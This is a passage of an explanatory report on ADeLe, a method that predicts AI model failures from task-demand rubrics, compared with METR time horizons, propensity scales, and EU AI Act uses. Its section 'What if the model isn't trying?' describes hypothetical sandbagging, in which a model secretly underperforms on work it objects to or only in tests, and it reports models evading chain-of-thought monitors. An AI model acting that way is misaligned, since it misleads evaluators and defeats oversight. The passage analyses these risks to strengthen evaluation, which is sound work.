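Human judgement may be a weaker predictor. The supplement cites an online challenge by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, in which people predicted GPT-4's performance only marginally better than chance.

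### How much do the 18 rubrics add?

The team also trained assessors on smaller sets of features, and on a single difficulty rating. For the latter they simply asked GPT-4o how difficult it thought each question was, from 1 to 5. These are the average AUROCs:

| Features | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| 11 broader dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
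| Six most important features | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| All but the extraneous dimensions | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| Extraneous dimensions only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |

(The supplement's captions for the difficulty ratings on new tasks and new benchmarks appear to be swapped. The table follows the ADeLe scores that each caption quotes for comparison.)

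Six features do almost as well as 19 on new benchmarks: calibrating knowns and unknowns, unguessability, formal science, conceptualisation, logical reasoning, and identifying relevant information. The team warn against dropping the others, because the most useful features vary between model families. Logical reasoning is the second most important for the Llama models but isn't in the top ten for the distilled DeepSeek models. This variation is a fair reason to keep a broad set of rubrics for future models, but it doesn't show that all 18 are needed for prediction now.

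The three extraneous dimensions (atypicality, volume and unguessability) reach an AUROC of 0.74 on familiar tasks without any information about reasoning or knowledge. The team see this as a fault in the benchmarks, where success depends partly on things like the number of answer options. But removing these dimensions from the full set of ratings lowers the AUROC by only about 0.01, which suggests that the other ratings contain much of the same information. On new benchmarks, the cognitive and knowledge ratings reach 0.73, compared with 0.64 for the extraneous ones.

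The single difficulty rating is the stronger challenge to ADeLe because it needs one question to GPT-4o instead of 18 and still reaches an AUROC of 0.70 on new benchmarks. The detailed ratings raise the AUROC to 0.75 and cut the calibration error from 0.090 to 0.037.

Most of the gain in ranking comes from models that don't write out their reasoning. For GPT-4o, the AUROC on new benchmarks rises from 0.73 with one rating to 0.83 with all 19 features. For o1, it rises from 0.67 to 0.71. For the two largest distilled DeepSeek models, the single rating is very slightly better than all 19 features.

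Someone who only wants to know which questions a reasoning model is most likely to fail may therefore do nearly as well with one easily obtained rating. But they would learn less about why the model is likely to fail, and their estimates of the probability of failure would be less accurate.

### Why do predictions get worse on new benchmarks?

Zhou and colleagues give two main explanations for the weaker predictions on new benchmarks. Their 63 tasks cover the possible combinations of demands sparsely, so a new benchmark may contain combinations that the assessor has never seen. The tasks also include few questions hard enough to make the strongest models fail. The researchers expect that better coverage could make predictions on new benchmarks as good as those on familiar tasks, but they haven't tested this.

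In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues add that mistakes in grading and annotation limit any assessor's score. An assessor that correctly predicts a success will be marked wrong if the grader records the answer as a failure. Some models also give different answers to the same question when it is repeated, and small changes in wording can change an answer without changing the demand levels.

These explanations are plausible, but thin coverage and a lack of hard questions can't account for everything. GPT-4o and the 14-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model answered the same questions with nearly the same accuracy, 71% and 70%, so the assessor had plenty of examples of failure for both. Yet on new benchmarks, the AUROC is 0.83 for GPT-4o and 0.69 for the DeepSeek model.

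Something about reasoning models therefore seems to make their failures harder to predict from these ratings. The cause may be randomness. The team note that developers usually run such models with settings that make their output vary, and a small slip early in a long chain of thought could spoil the answer. If so, more questions would help only up to a point. Alternatively, the rubrics may miss a demand that matters for long reasoning, which new rubrics could fix.

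### Is human time a good enough predictor?

METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI systems, uses one demand instead of 18: how long a task takes a person. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks that take people from about a second to 30 hours. They timed skilled professionals on most of them, ran AI models on the same tasks, and fitted this curve for each model:

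P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, β sets the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its success rate is 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes. Apart from the logarithms, ADeLe uses the same kind of curve for a single ability.

The ADeLe Team point out that METR's measure resembles their volume dimension and say it appeared "a few weeks later". METR's paper actually appeared nine days after Zhou and colleagues submitted their preprint on 9 March 2025, so it's unlikely that either group took the idea from the other. METR's researchers also credit earlier proposals for measuring AI by human time. They used more than 800 timed attempts by people, whereas GPT-4o estimated the volume levels in ADeLe.

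The ADeLe Team mainly objects that one dimension has limited power to explain or predict results. METR's own findings partly support this. Kwa and colleagues report that tasks of the same length vary widely in difficulty for models, and that models do worse on "messier" tasks even after accounting for length. The time a task takes humans also depends on who does it. On a set of METR's own software issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers.

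Difficulty also does not rise steadily with time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. They found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

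Still, in METR's original study, the logarithm of human time explained about 80% of the variation in success rates averaged across models. In the ADeLe battery, volume, the feature based on human time, ranks only eighth of 19 by importance. The difference probably reflects the tasks, since METR's range from seconds to many hours while ADeLe's are mostly exam-style questions. ADeLe's results therefore can't show how well time predicts success on long projects. A better test would be to rate METR's tasks with all 18 rubrics and see whether the ratings predict failures that time doesn't.

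METR also designed the time horizon for a different purpose, to track AI progress over the years in units people understand. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They trust this trend more than any single model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts every model's horizon in the same direction.

The estimates for single models are very uncertain. METR (2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Such an estimate is of little use to someone with a single five-hour task, but it can still show that models are improving quickly.

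### Newer models and agents

Zhou and colleagues ran the ADeLe tests themselves. The models they tested dated from early 2025 or earlier and answered text questions one at a time. The ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. Agents are systems that carry out a task over many steps, often with tools such as a web browser or code editor.

Today's leading models generally reason before they answer, so the weaker prediction results for o1 are probably a better guide to them than the strong results for GPT-4o. Assessors for these models would also have fewer failures to train on, because o1 already got 84% of the battery right and a stronger model would get more right unless the team added harder questions.

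Agents can also change what a task demands of them. An agent that can search the web may not need to know a medical fact, so a high knowledge rating no longer implies a likely failure. Agents can also fail for reasons that have little to do with the difficulty of the request, such as a tendency to give up early, for which ADeLe has no rubric. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1 and found that it had abandoned the task too early in 16.

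## What would this change in deployment, safety testing and regulation?

A forecast of failure is useful if somebody can act on it before the model answers. Zhou and colleagues name three ways to do so:

- Reject a task in advance when failure looks likely and would cause harm or expense. The task then goes to a person, or nobody does it.
- Route each task to the model that suits it best, which may be a cheap one.
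- Mark out safe operating areas, meaning kinds of task on which people can rely on the model without judging each case separately. With demand levels, an area might include everything up to level 2 in logical reasoning and level 3 in natural science.

They say better prediction makes these applications possible. Their experiments tested only the forecasts, so it's still unclear how much money a working system would save or how much harm it would prevent.

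### When is a forecast good enough to act on?

Suppose a firm gains 1 when a model succeeds at a task and loses 9 when it fails, and leaving the task undone is worth 0. If p is the chance of success, the expected value of delegating the task is:

p × 1 − (1 − p) × 9 = 10p − 9

This is positive only when p is above 0.9. If an employee could do the task for a net gain of 0.5, the model would have to exceed that gain, so p would have to be above 0.95.

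A firm can use the same calculation to decide which model should handle each task. Suppose a stronger model costs an extra 0.3 per task. If the cheap model has a 95% chance of success and the strong one 97%, the cheap model is the better choice, because its expected value is 0.5 and the strong model's is 0.4. If the chances are 80% and 96%, the firm should pay for the strong model.

A model's ability score doesn't settle such a case, because it marks the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time. Delegating tasks at that level would lose the firm 4 per task on average. On the logistic curve, the chance of success reaches 90% only when the ability exceeds the demand by ln(9)/k levels, where k is the curve's steepness. Two models with an ability of 4 can therefore differ a lot. If k is 1, the firm can delegate tasks up to level 1.8, and if k is 2, up to level 2.9. (This considers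 only one demand, and most tasks have several.)

A low average calibration error doesn't guarantee that the firm can rely on the forecasts either. An assessor could forecast 1,000 tasks and, for 900 of them, give forecasts below 0.9 that match the success rates perfectly. For the other 100 it forecasts 0.92, but the model succeeds on only 82. The calibration error is 0.01, about as low as the team's average on familiar tasks. But the firm delegates only those 100 tasks, so it loses 80 instead of gaining the 20 it expected.

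The firm should therefore use its own tasks to check the forecasts that are above its threshold. It needs a fairly large sample, since 92 successes in 100 would still be compatible with a true success rate of 85%.

Zhou and colleagues describe safe operating areas as those "where assurance is guaranteed", which is more than a statistical forecast can offer. If a model makes no errors on 300 tasks sampled from an area, a firm can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below about 1%, provided that future tasks resemble the sample.

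Firms should also be careful with ADeLe's headline figure. In a Microsoft blog post, the ADeLe Team reports that ADeLe predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure seems to be the AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right.

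### From errors to safety

Zhou and colleagues' case for a safety benefit is mostly about errors. In the supplement to the *Nature* paper, they write that predictable AI contributes to safety because it is important for anticipating and mitigating model errors.

Anticipating errors helps with accidents but not with misuse. When somebody asks a model to write a convincing phishing email, the harm comes from the model succeeding. An assessor that predicts success doesn't distinguish such a request from a legitimate one, although an ability profile could still help evaluators judge how dangerous a model would be if misused.

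Zhou and colleagues describe their paper as "purely focused on capabilities" and leave safety-related demands to future work. In the preprint, they invite other researchers to write rubrics for values and for propensities, meaning what a system tends to do rather than what it can do.

One of the paper's secondary authors, not Zhou, has since made a more ambitious proposal. That author wants to measure propensities such as deception and goal-directedness, and to use assessors to predict whether a situation will bring out dangerous behaviour. Developers could then keep the model out of such situations, even if they didn't trust its values.

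### Can propensities go on a scale too?

More of an ability is never worse, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15, but a reckless model might take the third and an overcautious one might take the first.

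They therefore give each question an ideal band with a lower limit l and an upper limit u, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. A model with propensity θ is likely to succeed if θ falls within the band:

P(success) = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, s sets how steeply the chance falls at the edges, and A scales the curve to peak at 1 in the middle of the band. Without an upper limit, the formula becomes the ordinary curve for an ability.

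The researchers tested four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, seeking company, and ultracrepidarianism (answering beyond what one knows). They instructed 12 models to show each tendency to different degrees, and the measured propensity usually followed the instructions closely. This is good evidence that the scale detects tendencies that researchers deliberately induce. A tendency that a model picked up in training and doesn't show in tests would be much harder to detect.

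So far, propensities have added little to prediction. On six existing benchmarks, adding three propensity ratings to the 18 demand levels raised the average AUROC by a statistically insignificant 0.0015 when the assessor had trained on all six. When the researchers left one benchmark out of training and predicted its results, the gain was 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. They also tried 360 reading questions, half of which had no answer in the text, so a habit of overreaching (ultracrepidarianism) should matter a great deal. Adding this propensity still raised the average AUROC by less than 0.02.

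Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more for agents and in social settings, but they haven't tested this. Their expectation is plausible because exam questions give a model few chances to be reckless or domineering.

In October 2026, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues) introduced a larger set of scales, with rubrics for 28 propensities. Some of these, such as Machiavellianism and the need for power, are closer to safety concerns. GPT-4o wrote 8,376 multiple-choice items, many set in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity, and GPT-5.1 rated them without seeing the intended bands. Its ratings matched the intended band exactly for 31% of items and came within one level at both ends of the band for 83%.

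This shows moderate agreement between two language models using the same rubrics. The researchers acknowledge that there is no ground truth for the bands, and they haven't yet measured any AI system with the battery. Hernández-Orallo co-wrote both propensity papers. Zhou didn't co-write either, though Romero-Alvarado and colleagues thank Zhou in theirs.

### What if the model isn't trying?

The most serious safety objection to ability scores is that if a model fails on purpose, evaluators will record a lack of ability.

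Suppose a model objects to a certain kind of work, but does it badly instead of refusing. It completes 80% of ordinary coding tasks, but only 50% of matched tasks presented as part of that work.

ADeLe's rubrics rate the knowledge and thinking a task needs, which should be about the same for matched tasks. An assessor using only those ratings would therefore give both versions nearly the same forecast and miss the gap. This is an inference from how the method works, not an experimental result.

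Withholding effort could also distort the ability scores considerably. If a model with an ability of 4 and a steepness of 1 held back enough to cut its success rate to five-eighths of normal at every level, as in the coding example, its success rate would fall to 50% at level 2.6 instead of level 4. Evaluators would then underestimate its ability by more than a level.

A firm may not care why a model fails if the model behaves the same way in testing and in use, because an assessor trained on its test results will still make good forecasts. The reason matters more if the model holds back in only one of those settings. If it holds back only in tests, evaluators could clear a model with dangerous skills because its scores understate them. If it holds back only in use, firms will trust it with work that it then does badly.

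Some of Zhou's co-authors have partly addressed the problem. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, recommends protocols to prevent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance in tests, such as running the tests in controlled environments with restricted access. This could stop a developer from preparing a model to fail particular questions, but the model could still underperform on its own after reading the task.

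Measuring propensities might help more, since a tendency to withhold effort is a propensity. The 28 propensities in the new battery don't include this one, although conscientiousness comes close. A model could also hide the tendency during the propensity test.

Evaluators could check a model's chain of thought for signs that it is holding back, but OpenAI reported in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra that models of this class could evade such monitoring under adversarial conditions. Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade the monitor.

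### Would ability profiles help regulators?

Zhou and colleagues think regulators need much the same kind of evaluation as companies. They write in their *Nature* paper that researchers, companies, outside evaluators, policymakers and regulators had all urgently demanded "rigorous, scalable and pipelined evaluation" (quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School, *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, 2026). By "pipelined" they mean that the whole process can run automatically on each new model.

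An ability profile is a reasonable candidate for measuring a model's generality under the EU AI Act. The Act places obligations on providers of general-purpose AI models, which it defines partly as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". Measuring generality requires looking beyond particular tasks, and Zhou and colleagues cite the Act's definition in their supplement as part of their case against relying on fixed benchmarks.

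Burden and three colleagues worked this out in detail in a study without Zhou, though all four also worked on ADeLe. They too reject simple averages across benchmarks, and propose measuring a model's abilities in four areas instead: attention, comprehension and expression, conceptualisation and learning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. A model would count as general-purpose if its average ability passed a threshold, or if enough of its separate abilities did.

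The threshold matters far more than the kind of average. These are some of their results, using the arithmetic mean:

| Model | Mean ability | Passes at 3.5 | Passes at 4.0 | Passes at 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 2.30 | No | No | No |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 3.73 | Yes | No | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No | No |
| Distilled DeepSeek, 14 billion parameters | 4.13 | Yes | Yes | No |
| o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

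Burden and colleagues leave the final choice of threshold to the authorities, but they write that 4.0 fits regulatory expectations well and would include models such as GPT-4o. However, their own scores put GPT-4o just below 4.0. That threshold would also exclude Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters. Under one of the Act's recitals, models with at least a billion parameters, trained at scale on a large amount of data, should count as general. A threshold of 3.5 would fit the law better, but it would still exclude GPT-3.5-Turbo, which few people would call a narrow system.

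The European Commission has so far taken a simpler approach. Its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) use a threshold of training computation as an indicative criterion for whether a model is general-purpose. According to the law firm Freshfields, a model above the threshold doesn't count if it can only do something narrow, such as transcribing speech, and one below it may count if it is general enough. This leaves some room for evidence from ability profiles. But the guidelines also treat the ability to generate language as a strong sign of generality, so most large language models would probably qualify without such evidence.

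Training computation is a crude proxy for generality, but a developer that wants to avoid the obligations can't lower it by having its model underperform on a test. Burden and colleagues acknowledge that developers might be able to game results near an ability threshold.

Ability profiles could also help determine when a modified model has changed enough to count as a new one under the Act. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) consider two approaches, one of which is to compare the model's capability profile, or its individual answers, before and after the modification. They too found it difficult to say where the threshold should be.

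### How do other frameworks compare?

Several institutions and researchers have proposed their own ways to describe what AI can do. The ADeLe Team criticise three that also divide AI's capabilities into several areas:

| Framework | Purpose | The team's criticism |
|---|---|---|
| OECD capability indicators (2025) | Give policymakers an account of what AI can do | Experts assign the levels, without deriving them from test results |
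| Google DeepMind's cognitive framework (March 2026) | Measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI) | It has a theoretical taxonomy but no general scales |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' *A Definition of AGI* (2025) | Define AGI and give a percentage score against the definition | It has no general scales |

The team uses "general scales" to mean scales like ADeLe's, which rate tasks and models in the same units. In the supplement, Zhou and colleagues argue that a percentage score doesn't measure capability unless the evaluation accounts for task demands or difficulty.

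The criticism is fair if the aim is to predict results on new tasks. The team go further and claim that approaches without general scales can't achieve high explanatory and predictive power, but they don't directly test their own approach against these three frameworks. Predicting which exam questions a model will fail is also a slightly odd standard for a definition of AGI, which is supposed to establish what would count as AGI.

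The team are less critical of the OECD's approach, which they accept is simpler and can complement theirs, especially for policymakers. A minister who wants to know roughly how good AI is at language or problem-solving probably doesn't need 18 logistic curves. Expert judgement can also cover abilities that ADeLe doesn't yet measure, such as those of robots. The team say the initial choice of taxonomy matters fairly little, as long as researchers then test how well it predicts results. Researchers could presumably test the OECD's categories in the same way.

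### Has anyone adopted demand scales?

No regulator, AI company or independent evaluator appears to have publicly adopted ADeLe's demand scales in its official procedures. The ADeLe Team says only that ADeLe has "potential" as a standard framework for policymaking and security auditing.

The Joint Research Centre's studies are the closest thing to adoption of capability-based evaluation. The European Commission (2025) expects them to inform its work under the AI Act, but each gives the opinion of outside experts, and Burden and colleagues' report includes a notice that it doesn't necessarily reflect the Commission's position. Microsoft supported the ADeLe research and some Microsoft researchers took part, while an OpenAI grant supports Hernández-Orallo's work. This involvement doesn't show that either company uses demand scales to decide which models to release.
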